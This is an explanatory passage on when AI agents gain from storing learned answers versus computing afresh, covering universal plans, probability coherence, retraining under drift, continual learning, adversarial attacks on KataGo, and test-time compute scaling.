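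Settling for a decent result doesn't always help either. In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues studied decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. They constructed problems that are short to describe but have no small circuit that comes within even a polynomial factor of the best expected reward. This holds unless P/poly contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is even less likely than P/poly containing NP.

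In this construction, the agent has to convince a sceptical examiner who asks random questions. A perfect agent could convince the examiner of the answer to any problem in that larger class, so a small circuit that did the agent's job reasonably well could be used to solve all those problems.

Incomplete information also makes storage difficult. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) considers agents that see only part of the state they are in. Even with unlimited preparation, there is most likely no way for such an agent to follow the best policy with a practical amount of time and memory per decision.

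### Checking whether probabilities are coherent

A set of probability judgements is coherent if they all follow from a single probability distribution over the possible situations. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, a 60% chance of wind and a 20% chance of both. These judgements are incoherent because they imply a 110% chance of rain or wind. A bookmaker could sell the forecaster a $1 bet on rain for 70 cents and a $1 bet on wind for 60 cents, then buy from the forecaster a $1 bet on both happening for 20 cents. The forecaster pays $1.10 overall and gets back at most $1, whatever the weather.

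Each extra event doubles the number of possible situations to check. In general, deciding whether a set of judgements is coherent is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as 3SAT, because we can treat each clause of a 3SAT formula as a statement and give it a probability of 100%. These judgements are coherent exactly when some situation makes every clause true, which is the 3SAT question. The problem is also in NP, because any coherent set of k judgements has a short proof, which is a mixture of at most k + 1 situations that gives all k probabilities.

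Jonsson and Bäckström's reasoning therefore applies to coherence. If small, fast networks could check every set of judgements correctly, their parameters would be advice for an NP-complete problem, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Unless it does collapse, any such family of networks will make mistakes about some sets, regardless of training.

Producing coherent judgements can be much easier than checking someone else's. An agent could pick one possible situation and answer every question as if that situation were certain. Its answers would be coherent and quick to compute, but useless. The task becomes hard again if the agent must also give everything possible a probability above zero. Coherence requires it to give impossible statements a probability of zero, so a formula would get a positive probability exactly when some choice of values satisfied it. Anyone could then solve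 3SAT by asking the agent for probabilities. Camara's exception for separable utility functions has a similar drawback, because it limits what an agent can care about.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about how size and time grow, so it doesn't rule out a network that handles every case up to some limit. With 20 variables, for example, a large enough circuit could test all million or so possible combinations of values.

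It also concerns the worst cases, which an agent may never meet. Suppose a company forecasts the probability that sales will rise in each of the next 30 months, and the probability that they will rise in both months of each neighbouring pair. There are about a billion possible patterns of rises, but the company only has to check that the three probabilities for each neighbouring pair are consistent. If all 29 pairs pass, a single distribution over the patterns can produce all the forecasts. A small network could learn this check and be right every time. For other streams, a network may still make few mistakes if the hard cases rarely come up.

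This isn't guaranteed, however. Allender and colleagues note that, under the same assumption as before, they can choose their problems so that every small circuit does badly on a substantial fraction of states. An agent could still happen to meet states that a small circuit handles well, but someone would have to test that on its actual decisions.

The theorem also applies to fresh computation. A planner that was always small and fast would be a small, fast universal plan, so it can't exist unless the hierarchy collapses. But fresh computation can take longer on the cases that arise. With 60 yes-or-no features, a complete table needs about 10¹⁸ entries, but an agent that makes a million decisions uses at most one in a trillion of them. It can spend an hour on a hard case if it has the time, but if it has to answer within a second, it may do no better than a trained network.

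The individual answers need not be long. In Jonsson and Bäckström's problems, every solvable starting position has a solution of at most 8n³ + 2n steps, and only the number of starting positions makes a complete plan unmanageable. In *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson compared such plans with macros, which are named sequences of actions that longer plans can reuse, and found that neither format can always replace the other. An agent that can't store a complete policy may therefore still be able to store compact solutions to the problems it has met. Feldman's argument for remembering rare cases also supports storing them.

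Randomness may help too. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, by Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, lets universal plans make random choices and loosens the requirement that they always reach the goal. No small, fast plan of this kind works for every planning problem, but such plans do exist for a restricted class of problems, even though planning in that class is as hard as planning in general. But in tests on several kinds of problem, neither the paper's randomized planner nor an ordinary one was consistently faster.

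Jonsson and Bäckström warn against reading their theorem too negatively. They expect universal plans to have great advantages where conditions change quickly, and they point out that a small, fast universal plan exists for any problem whose shortest solution a planner can find in polynomial time. But a planner can also solve these problems quickly from scratch, so storing the answers saves less.

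### Which problems gain from preparation

Knowledge compilation is the study of when preparation makes a hard problem easy. Each problem has a part that stays fixed, such as a set of rules, and a part that varies, such as a question about them. Compiling means processing the fixed part once, for as long as it takes, into something of manageable size that makes every later question quick to answer.

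Suppose a computer maker has complicated rules about which of its 1,000 components work together. Finding out whether any valid machine includes component 417 may be very hard. But there are only 1,000 questions of this kind, so the maker can work out all the answers in advance and store them in a short table. It can do the same for pairs of components, of which there are about 500,000.

Customers might instead ask about any list of components, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists. Compiling probably can't make all of these questions easy, for the same reason that small, fast universal plans probably can't exist. A fixed set of rules can contain every possible 3SAT clause on n variables, with a switch to turn each clause on. A customer can then pose any 3SAT formula of that size by choosing which switches to turn on, so the compiled rules would be advice for solving 3SAT. Preparation helps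 most when the difficulty lies in the fixed rules, and much less when the questions can encode hard problems.

An agent can keep its beliefs coherent by compiling. For each statement that might come up, it can work out the lowest and highest probabilities that fit everything it already believes. If it gives rain a 70% chance and wind a 60% chance, the chance of both must be between 30% and 60%. The agent can store that range and then immediately reject a judgement of 20%, however long the range took to compute.

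The table of stored ranges works for one new judgement at a time. Suppose the agent knows only that tomorrow can't bring both a rail strike and a normal train service. A 70% chance of a strike fits that belief, and so does a 60% chance of normal service, but the agent can't coherently hold both. Once it accepts the first judgement, the highest coherent probability for normal service falls from 100% to 30%, and the stored range is then out of date. Each new belief can change the ranges for many others, so the table saves less computation the more often the agent learns something new.

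## Allowing for change and for opponents

Prices, rules and the agent's own goals can all change after training, which engineers call drift. As drift continues, learned answers become less accurate, until using them loses more than it saves. Only the uses before that point help offset the training, so the break-even calculation needs a time limit.

### How often to retrain

Suppose an agent makes D decisions a day, and each learned answer at first saves S compared with computing afresh. The loss from using old answers then grows by g per decision per day. After t days a learned answer saves S − gt, so it saves nothing after S/g days. The average saving up to then is S/2. One round of training therefore saves D × (S/g) × (S/2), or DS²/(2g), before its answers expire. That exceeds the up-front cost, F, only if

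2Fg < D × S²

The agent's builders can also retrain it before the answers expire. If they retrain every T days, training costs an average of F/T a day. The answers are T/2 days old on average, so staleness costs DgT/2 a day. Retraining less often lowers the first cost and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2F / (Dg))

Retraining and staleness together then cost √(2FDg) a day. Paying up front is worthwhile if this is less than D × S, the amount the answers would save each day if they never went stale. Squaring both sides gives the same condition as before.

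Without drift, an agent with F = $1,000,000, D = 5,000 and S = $10 would save $50,000 a day and break even after 20 days. The table shows what happens at different rates of drift.

| g | Answers expire after | Best retraining interval | Daily cost of retraining and staleness | Net daily saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 1,000 days | 200 days | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| $0.25 | 40 days | 40 days | $50,000 | $0 |
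| $1 | 10 days | 20 days | $100,000 | −$50,000 |

At g = $1, the answers expire before the best date for retraining, so the agent should compute afresh. Training and computing afresh are equally good at g = $0.25. That threshold rises in proportion to D, so agents that make more decisions can benefit from training despite faster drift. An agent with 20,000 decisions a day could tolerate drift of up to $1.

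Updating an existing model may also cost less than training the first one. If each update cost $200,000, the agent with g = $1 could retrain about every nine days and net roughly $5,300 a day. It would still need about 150 days to recover the extra $800,000 spent on the first training.

Some changes come all at once, as when a new tax rule takes effect. If every such change makes all the learned answers useless and the builders notice immediately, each round of training has to save at least as much work as it took, and do so before the next change. In the example, changes must therefore be more than 20 days apart on average.

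Estimates of g should reflect the questions people actually ask. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that ordinary methods for detecting drift check whether the data have changed but ignore which questions people are asking. A model can be badly out of date about cases that nobody asks about. The paper therefore measures staleness as the model's expected loss on actual queries minus its loss when it was new. A shop should measure its refund agent's staleness the same way, since a change in the rules for returning pianos hardly matters if nobody returns one.

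*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) gives a limit on the number of retrainings that doesn't assume losses grow steadily. Suppose that successive weekly versions of a model never differ by more than $1 in the losses they cause in any week, and that retraining costs $900. Over 52 weeks, adding one more retraining to r existing ones saves at most (52 − r)² dollars. This first drops below $900 at r = 23, so the builders never need to consider more than 23 retrainings. The limit is generous, since the square-root formula would recommend retraining only about every 42 weeks if each week of age added $1 to the weekly loss.

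### Updating some answers and not others

Builders who want to save computation might update only the answers that seem most out of date. A partial update can make an agent incoherent even if it was coherent before the change and would be coherent again after a full update.

Suppose the hire in the dean's office at first cares most about titles, ranks the contracts A, B, C from best to worst, and remembers which contract is better in each pair. Then the rent goes up, money becomes more important, and the right ranking becomes C, B, A. The hire reconsiders two of the pairs and now prefers B to A and C to B, but keeps the old preference for A over C. Each preference was right when the hire worked it out, but together they form a cycle, which the dean can exploit as before.

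The hire could update the three pairs one at a time in six orders, four of which produce a cycle along the way. The hire avoids a cycle only by updating the comparison of A and C second. More generally, an agent avoids cycles if each update only swaps two options that are next to each other in its current ranking, because the result is always another ranking. Storing one number per contract also prevents cycles, although a mixture of old and new numbers may give the wrong ranking.

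An agent also updates only partially if it uses learned answers for familiar decisions and computes answers afresh for new ones. Its fresh answers reflect current prices and its learned answers reflect prices at the time of training, so the two can contradict each other even if each is correct for the prices it was based on. This is a problem for the objection from new decisions, because the obvious way to address that objection is to compute afresh only when a decision is new. A test with linked questions should therefore combine answers produced at different times.

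### Habits that outlast their reward

Animals can also keep acting on stale answers. Around 1980, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. They then paired the food with an injection that made the rats ill, away from the lever, so the rats no longer wanted the food. When they gave the rats the lever again, they delivered no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about the results of pressing. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

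After moderate training, these rats pressed less than rats whose food had kept its value. They seemed to take into account both what the lever produced and what that was now worth. But Adams found that after much longer training, rats pressed about as much as if the food were still attractive, even though they would have refused to eat it.

The rats knew enough to stop pressing the lever, since they had learned both that it produced food and that the food made them ill. After long training, they apparently pressed it regardless of the reasons for doing so. A trained network that maps situations directly to actions could have the same weakness. Telling it that the goal has changed helps only if the goal is one of its inputs and it was trained to use that input.

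Long training doesn't always have this effect. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods can remain sensitive to devaluation after a lot of practice. The effect has also been hard to reproduce in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and others reported five failed attempts to induce such habits in the laboratory.

### A world bigger than the agent

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and his former student Khurram Javed argue that an agent should keep learning even if the world stays the same. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis. According to Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta that reported on a talk by Javed, the hypothesis is that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy.

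MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) gives one reason to expect this. An agent is part of its environment, so a complete model of the environment would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton adds that the world also contains many other agents, and concludes that any agent has to rely on severe approximations. An agent does best with an approximation that suits the part of the world it is in, so it has to learn again when it moves.

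This kind of continual adjustment is called tracking. Sutton, Koop and Silver reported in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007) that tracking can beat any method that settles on a fixed solution, even when the problem never changes. Koop describes the experiments in detail in *Investigating Experience* (2008).

In the simplest one, an agent wanders at random among twenty positions, ten black and ten white, and predicts the colour it will see when it looks. Its only memory is a single adjustable number. The best fixed prediction, 50% black, has an average loss of 0.69 on a standard measure of error. An agent that shifted its prediction sharply towards each colour it saw reduced the loss to 0.10 when it looked on 80% of steps, and to 0.45 when it looked on 20%. An agent that adjusted too sharply did worse than the fixed prediction, because it became overconfident and took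 too long to correct itself after crossing into the other region.

The second experiment used Go on a 5 × 5 board. One program learned general values for patterns of stones from 250,000 games against itself. The other started each game with no knowledge and simulated 10,000 games from the current position before every move. In one position, a black group can survive only if Black plays in a corner. Playing in the centre is usually better, so the first program plays there and loses the group, while the second learns from its simulations that the corner is better in this position.

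| Largest patterns the programs could recognize | Games won by the tracking program | Its computing time per game | Training time of the fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 62.5% | 3.5 minutes | 10.1 minutes |
| 2 × 2 | 80.5% | 5.7 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| 3 × 3 | 86.5% | 9.1 minutes | 22.2 minutes |

The experiment is good evidence that tracking improves play, but not that it saves computing time. The tracking program came out ahead on time when Koop trained the fixed program from scratch for every game, which he did to keep one unlucky round of training from affecting all the results. Someone who only wanted to play Go would train the fixed program once and keep it. After three games, it would have used less computing time than the tracking program in every row of the table.

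It also doesn't show that general knowledge is useless. David Silver, who developed the underlying Go program, tested three versions against the weakest setting of another program, GnuGo. The version with only long-term knowledge, learned once in training, won 5% of its games. The version with only short-term knowledge, computed afresh, won 18%, and the version with both won 32%.

### Does the agent have to keep learning?

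Sutton and Javed's interviewers objected, among other things, that AI companies can generate as much artificial training data as they like, and that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulators. Javed replied that people have to decide which artificial data are useful, and engineers have to correct the simulator whenever they find that it differs from the real world. His reply is mainly about cost. The engineers' work belongs in F, and the company has to pay for some of it again each time the world changes, but the expense may still be worthwhile for something as valuable as a self-driving car.

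A third objection was that language models already learn from what users tell them during a conversation. Sutton answered that "their weights never change". But his own two-colour experiment suggests that this may not matter so much. The tracking agent adjusts its memory by a fixed rule, so its prediction is a fixed function of the colours it has seen. A trained network that took the recent colours as input could make the same predictions without changing its weights, provided the input held enough of the recent past and the network had learned during training to use it.

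Sutton isn't against paying for training once, either. He expects people to copy a trained robot and let each copy keep learning, instead of training every robot from scratch. This would spread the cost of the first training over all the copies.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to formalise the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!*. Earlier work limited the agent's memory or computing power, but these researchers instead treat the agent as a small program running inside a world that can carry out any computation, so the world is always bigger than the agent. They measure an agent by its "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. By this measure, an agent that stops learning is always suboptimal.

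That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. In their experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues score an agent by how much continued learning reduces its prediction errors compared with an agent that has stopped learning. An agent can raise its score by seeking out experiences it hasn't yet learned to predict. Someone who runs a refund desk, however, would rather have an agent that avoids surprises.

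Continual learning is also still difficult in practice. In the same experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler networks without the usual non-linear steps did better as they grew. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) say in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that existing test environments are a poor guide because they include unnatural changes and don't capture the difference in size between agent and world. In the interview, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones, "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue the idea. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the company hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts. But Sutton told a conference in July 2026 that he can't yet build the design behind it (Hu, 2026, *Turing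 Award Winner Richard Sutton*).

An agent that learns after every decision is also always partly updated, so it could end up with cycles like the hire's unless each lesson changes all the related answers. And the big world hypothesis doesn't predict how fast any particular agent's answers will expire. A refund agent that deals with the same shop's customers every day stays in a small part of the world, so g could be low even if the world is vastly bigger than the agent.

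### Options that no earlier model contained

Drift changes the value of familiar options, but other changes add options that nobody had thought of. Economists usually model this by assuming a complete list of possibilities and an agent who is aware of only some of them. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, doubts that such a list exists. A decision tree is a diagram of an agent's choices, the chance events that may follow and the results. Hammond calls a tree "enlivened" when it gains branches that the agent couldn't have included in any practical model beforehand.

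Hammond's first example is Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Economists often use the story to illustrate changing tastes and the value of committing oneself in advance, but Hammond reads it as a story about a growing decision tree. The sorceress Circe warns Odysseus about the Sirens, tells him to block his crew's ears with wax, and explains that he can listen safely if the crew ties him to the mast. Each piece of advice adds something to a decision that had looked simpler. Similarly, an investor choosing a portfolio can't list all the goods that will be for sale when the money is spent, because some haven't been invented.

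An agent can still be coherent within the tree it has. Hammond cuts the tree off where the agent can no longer follow it and puts a number at each cut, estimating how good the missing part would turn out to be. The agent then works backward from those numbers in the ordinary way. Hammond shows that the standard argument for maximizing expected utility can be adapted to such trees. Chess programs do something similar when they look a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning.

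Such estimates are natural to learn in training. They also make the form of the stored knowledge important. A stored ranking of only his original options would have been useless to Odysseus when Circe suggested the mast, but if he had stored how much he valued survival and hearing the song, he could have evaluated her suggestion at once. A new invention is harder to evaluate, since he might have no stored value for what it provides.

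This kind of growth also limits what the agent can predict from a log. The Good-Turing estimate assumes a stable stream, so it can't account for options that didn't exist while the agent was keeping the log. An estimate at a cut may also change once the missing branches appear, so a choice made before the tree grew can conflict with one made afterwards.

### Opponents who choose the decisions

So far, the agent's mistakes have not affected which decisions it faces. An opponent looks for those mistakes and then keeps presenting the decisions that cause them, so an average over past cases is a poor guide to future losses.

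Suppose the shop saves 50 cents per request by using learned answers instead of computing afresh. For one rare type of request, the learned answer leads the shop to pay out $200 that it would have refused after a fresh computation. If customers send this type once in 100,000 requests, the mistakes cost an average of a fifth of a cent per request, and the shop can ignore them. But if a fraudster discovers the mistake and this type grows to more than one request in 400, the mistakes cost more than the learned answers save. Before the fraud, a random test of 3,000 requests would have had only about a 3% chance of including one of this type.

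The shop can limit the damage by having a person review any learned answer that suddenly pays out unusually often. If the review starts after ten payments, each flaw costs at most $2,000 before someone looks at it. This works less well against an opponent who can make every request look different, or when a single mistake is ruinous.

Go provides the best-known example of a strong program with a weakness that ordinary opponents had not exposed. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than the best human players. Amateurs could beat their program, but it won most of its games against KataGo by drawing it into unusual positions. In the most effective attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small enemy group, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A strong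 amateur later learned the method and used it to beat a top program without help from a computer.

KataGo combines a trained network with search, so the failure involved fresh computation as well as learned answers. More search time made the attack less successful but didn't stop it. The search uses the network to judge the positions it reaches, so if the network misjudges a ring, the search must extend as far as the capture to correct the error. Fresh computation that ends with a learned estimate can therefore repeat the mistakes in that estimate.

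KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested that version, another that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and one with a different type of network. The defences made the original attack much less effective, but newly trained attackers still beat every version in most games. On those results, the protection from retraining lasts only until an opponent finds another weakness, and the builders can't use the past pace of change in the world to predict when that will happen.

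## Training a method of deciding, and choosing when to use it

A program that sorts names works out the order of each list rather than storing answers. Twenty names can arrive in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, far too many for a table, but a standard program can sort any of them with at most 69 comparisons. A programmer writes it once, and the work is worthwhile even if nobody sorts the same list twice.

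This suggests a second reply to the objection from new decisions. Training can give an agent a method for working out answers, which the agent can reuse even if none of its decisions recur. The method still takes some computation each time, so the agent also needs a rule for when using it is worthwhile.

### Learning, running and storing

Such an agent has three costs. Its builders pay L once for it to learn the method, running the method costs r per decision, and storing the results costs extra. Suppose an untrained agent would spend c on each decision, and both c and r include expected losses. Training then breaks even after

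L / (c − r)

decisions. This has the same form as the earlier break-even number, but the count includes every decision the method can handle, however new.

Suppose that the training cost L is $10,000, that an untrained agent spends 55 cents on search per decision, and that a trained one spends 15 cents. Training breaks even after 25,000 decisions. Over a million decisions, it saves a net $390,000, even if no two decisions are alike.

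Now suppose that storing a result costs one cent and that checking the store costs half a cent per decision. If half of the million decisions are repeats, storage saves $75,000 of computation and costs $10,000. If only 5% are repeats, storage saves $7,500 and costs $14,500, so the agent should discard its results, although the method was still worth learning.

New decisions are therefore a strong objection to storing results but a much weaker one to learning a method, unless the method fails on them. A programmer can prove that a sorting program works on every list, but a learned method comes with no such proof.

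### How search and training improve each other

AlphaZero, one of the self-taught programs in the chess tournament, combines a learned policy with fresh search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, a 2024 paper on how such programs improve with size, describes the two outputs of its neural network. Given a position, the network estimates how good the position is and assigns a probability to each possible move. AlphaZero then explores possible continuations, each time following the move with the highest value of

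Q + w × P × √n / (1 + m)

Here Q is the average result the search has found after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of continuations tried from the position, m is the number of those that began with this move, and w is a constant. At first the search mostly follows the network's probabilities. As m grows, the second term shrinks and the search results matter more.

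Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search then tries 64 continuations, 12 starting with A, 48 with B and 4 with C, because B keeps turning out well. These counts give new probabilities of about 19%, 75% and 6%, and AlphaZero trains the network to predict them. The next time a similar position arises, the search starts with B and needs fewer continuations to find a good move.

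Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, explains that the loop works because the network plays better with search than alone, so games played with search are better training examples than games the network plays by itself. Repeating the loop takes the program from random moves to superhuman play without human examples. Thomas Anthony and others developed a similar procedure in 2017 and called it expert iteration, with a slow search as the expert and a fast network as its apprentice.

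The computation used in these practice games belongs in L. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, makes the same distinction for language models. Developers can let a model compute for longer either to serve a user's request or to produce better data for training the next model.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, learn a method too. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt many problems whose answers a program can check, then adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. When it gets a new problem, the model can reuse what it learned about breaking a problem into steps or checking a result.

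However, learning a better method can increase the computation each decision needs. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 3.6, which it was probably built from. With answers of the same length, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its improvement came from its ability to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. In the break-even formula, this raised the computing part of r, so the training is worthwhile only if expected losses fall by more than that increase.

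### How much computation training replaces

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Jones measured how far training can replace it in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and varied the size of the search before each move. On the largest board, ten times as much training made up for about a 15-fold cut in test-time compute, down to a search of a single position.

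Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The ratio compares multiples, so ten times more training can still take far more computation than the search it saves on one move. Training also takes more computation as the world grows, and the minimum needed to train a perfect player rose sevenfold with each step in board size.

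Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a developer should spend extra computation on a larger language model or on longer thinking by a small one. A model with M times as many parameters takes M times as much computation both to train and to run. If the developer keeps the small model and puts the whole difference into its answers, each answer can use

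M + 3(M − 1) / R

times as much computation as before. R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number in its training data. The 3 is there because training takes about three times as much computation per token as generating text. For a model 14 times larger, the formula gives these results:

| R | Computation per answer that the small model can use |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times as much |
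| 0.79 | 63 times as much |
| 22 | 16 times as much |

On competition mathematics problems, longer thinking usually beat the larger model when the questions were easy or medium, or when R was low. The larger model was usually better for the hardest questions or for heavy use. The break-even sum predicts the effect of heavy use, because heavier use spreads the training compute over more answers.

Snell and colleagues found that extra test-time compute did very little for hard questions, which they defined as those the small model seldom got right. This is a problem for the objection from new decisions. A new decision may be easy, and then thinking longer could be enough. But if it is new because the agent lacks the necessary skill, more training may help where fresh computation doesn't.

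Later work found larger gains from test-time compute, but the gains depended on how the model used it. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with a billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of mathematics problems. To do so, the smaller model needed a strategy suited to the model itself, the difficulty of the problem and the second model that scored its steps. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies on eight open models and found that none was best in every case.

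One common strategy is to generate several answers and let a judge pick one. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study this in a simple mathematical model. With a perfect judge, once there are enough answers, doubling their number cuts the average squared error to a quarter. More answers can make the result worse if the judge is poor. Suppose an agent's estimates of an item's value are typically off by $10, but the judge picks the one closest to a figure $20 too high. With enough estimates, the chosen one will be off by nearly $20. They also find that the advantage of test-time compute over more training data shrinks as the task gets harder.

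The amount of sampling an agent will do also affects what its builders should train. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, choose the size of a model, the length of its training and the number of answers it generates all at once. If each answer has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is

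1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each answer has a 10% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 27 independent answers is correct is about 94%. In one test, models had to supply the missing last word of a passage. A model with 37 million parameters solved 49.9% of the items with about 27 answers per item. A model with 455 million parameters could produce only about two answers with the same computation, and solved 27.3%. Both models took the same computation to train, because the smaller one was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 20.

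This favours small models trained for unusually long. But Roberts and colleagues count an item as solved if any of the answers is right, whereas a real agent also has to recognise the right one. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for models as large as the leading ones.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a figure close to Jones's for current reasoning models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models with about a tenth of the training computation needed about 14 times as many tokens as the others to reach the same score (1.6 million versus 111,300). The paper describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but its token counts give 14. The comparison is rough because it mixes models from different companies and dates. Models with more training are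 also often larger and use more computation per token, so the difference in computation may be smaller than the difference in tokens.

Reinforcement learning looks like a much less efficient substitute for test-time compute. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that ten times more reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as three times more test-time compute. By that estimate, matching 100 times more test-time compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

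Reinforcement learning was good value at first because developers had used so little of it. In Ord's illustration, going from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, the initial training on text. If that cuts the tokens needed for a given result to a third, the extra training pays for itself once running the old model would have cost about 14% as much as pretraining. The next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning costs ten times as much and saves a third as much per answer, so it needs about 30 times as many answers to break even, and the one after that needs about 30 times as many again.

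In a reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of this but points out that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla puts the median fall at a factor of 73 a year for one widely used index of AI ability. Part of that fall comes from training smaller models for longer, which replaces test-time compute with training.

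An exchange rate also suggests how to divide a budget. Suppose ten times more training replaces 10ᵃ times as much computation per decision, so that a is about 1.18 at Jones's rate and 0.5 at Ord's. Adding 1% to the training then cuts the running costs by about a%. More training is worthwhile until the cost of that 1% equals the saving, which happens when

training cost = a × number of decisions × running cost per decision

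At Jones's rate, training should get about 54% of the total compute. At Ord's rate, reinforcement learning should get half as much compute as running the model. New decisions count toward the number of decisions if the extra training helps with them as much as it does with the questions in these tests.

Developers can also train a model to need fewer steps. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) calls test-time compute "un-amortized inference" because the model repeats the same kind of deliberation for every query. DatologyAI trained models to answer questions about images, using data selected for short, correct answers. Its 4-billion-parameter model used 35 times less computation per correct answer than a wordy model from another developer, and was about one percentage point less accurate. DatologyAI sells data selection, and the fairer comparison is with the same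 model trained on the unselected data, which used 2.3 times as much computation per correct answer. Long reasoning still did better than short answers in one of eight groups of tasks at that size, and in four for 2-billion-parameter models.

### Preparing for related questions

An agent may also know the background of a decision before it knows what it has to decide. When the language models in Lin and colleagues' experiments wrote notes on the background in advance, they needed about a fifth of the test-time compute to reach the same accuracy.

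Suppose writing the notes takes 20 times as many tokens as answering one question without them, and the notes then cut each answer to a fifth of its length. If tokens generated in advance cost a tenth as much, as Lin and colleagues assume, the notes save money from the third question on. With ten questions, the average cost falls by a factor of 2.5, which matches their result. If all tokens cost the same, the notes break even only at the 25th question. Preparation is therefore much more attractive when users are in a hurry and the agent would otherwise be idle.

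The notes could also hurt performance. When the models had plenty of test-time compute, they did slightly better without the notes, perhaps because the notes included irrelevant material. In a more realistic test, coding agents explored a collection of software before learning which feature to add. This preparation reduced the tokens they needed by a factor of up to about 1.5 when the budget was small, but with a large budget, agents that had not prepared were better at identifying which files to change.

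*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) tests a model that stores the results of preparation inside the network instead of in written notes. Before the model loses access to earlier text, it goes over that text several times and adjusts a set of temporary weights. More passes made it better at problems that required multi-step reasoning about the lost text, although the experiments used fairly small models.

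### Tests with unfamiliar tasks

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system handles tasks it hasn't practised. In ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver sees how a few coloured patterns change and has to change another one in the same way. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive environments without instructions, so the agent has to experiment to find out what to do.

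Fresh computation helps a lot on these tasks. Ord finds that the ARC-AGI-1 scores of several families of OpenAI's reasoning models rise at a rate that would take them from 20% to 80% with 100 times more test-time compute. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at a cost of only 52 cents per task.

People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, but leading AI models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

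High scores on tests like these are good evidence that training can help with new tasks. The foundation limits access to the test environments, so the models are unlikely to have memorised solutions. But the format is public, and developers can practise on similar tasks. A high score therefore shows that a method works across one family of tasks, which may not include refund requests or job offers.

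The tests also reveal little about coherence, because they score each task separately and never ask the solver to choose between outcomes.

### When fresh computation is worth its cost

An agent that has both a learned answer and a method of working one out must choose between them. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general rule for this by treating computation as an action with a cost and an expected benefit. The value of a computation is

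expected loss if the agent acts now − expected loss if it computes first − cost of computing

The agent should compute if this is greater than zero. The computation has no benefit if it can't change what the agent does.

Suppose a customer asks the shop for a $200 refund, and the claim has a 10% chance of being false. The refund agent has learned to approve it, which has an expected loss of $20. A fresh check costs $3, including the delay. It flags 80% of false claims but also 1% of genuine ones, and wrongly rejecting a genuine claim costs the shop $300 in future business.

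If the agent rejects every claim that the check flags, false claims that get through cost an average of 10% × 20% × $200, or $4. True claims that it wrongly rejects cost 90% × 1% × $300, or $2.70. The check reduces the expected loss from $20 to $6.70, so it is well worth its $3 price.

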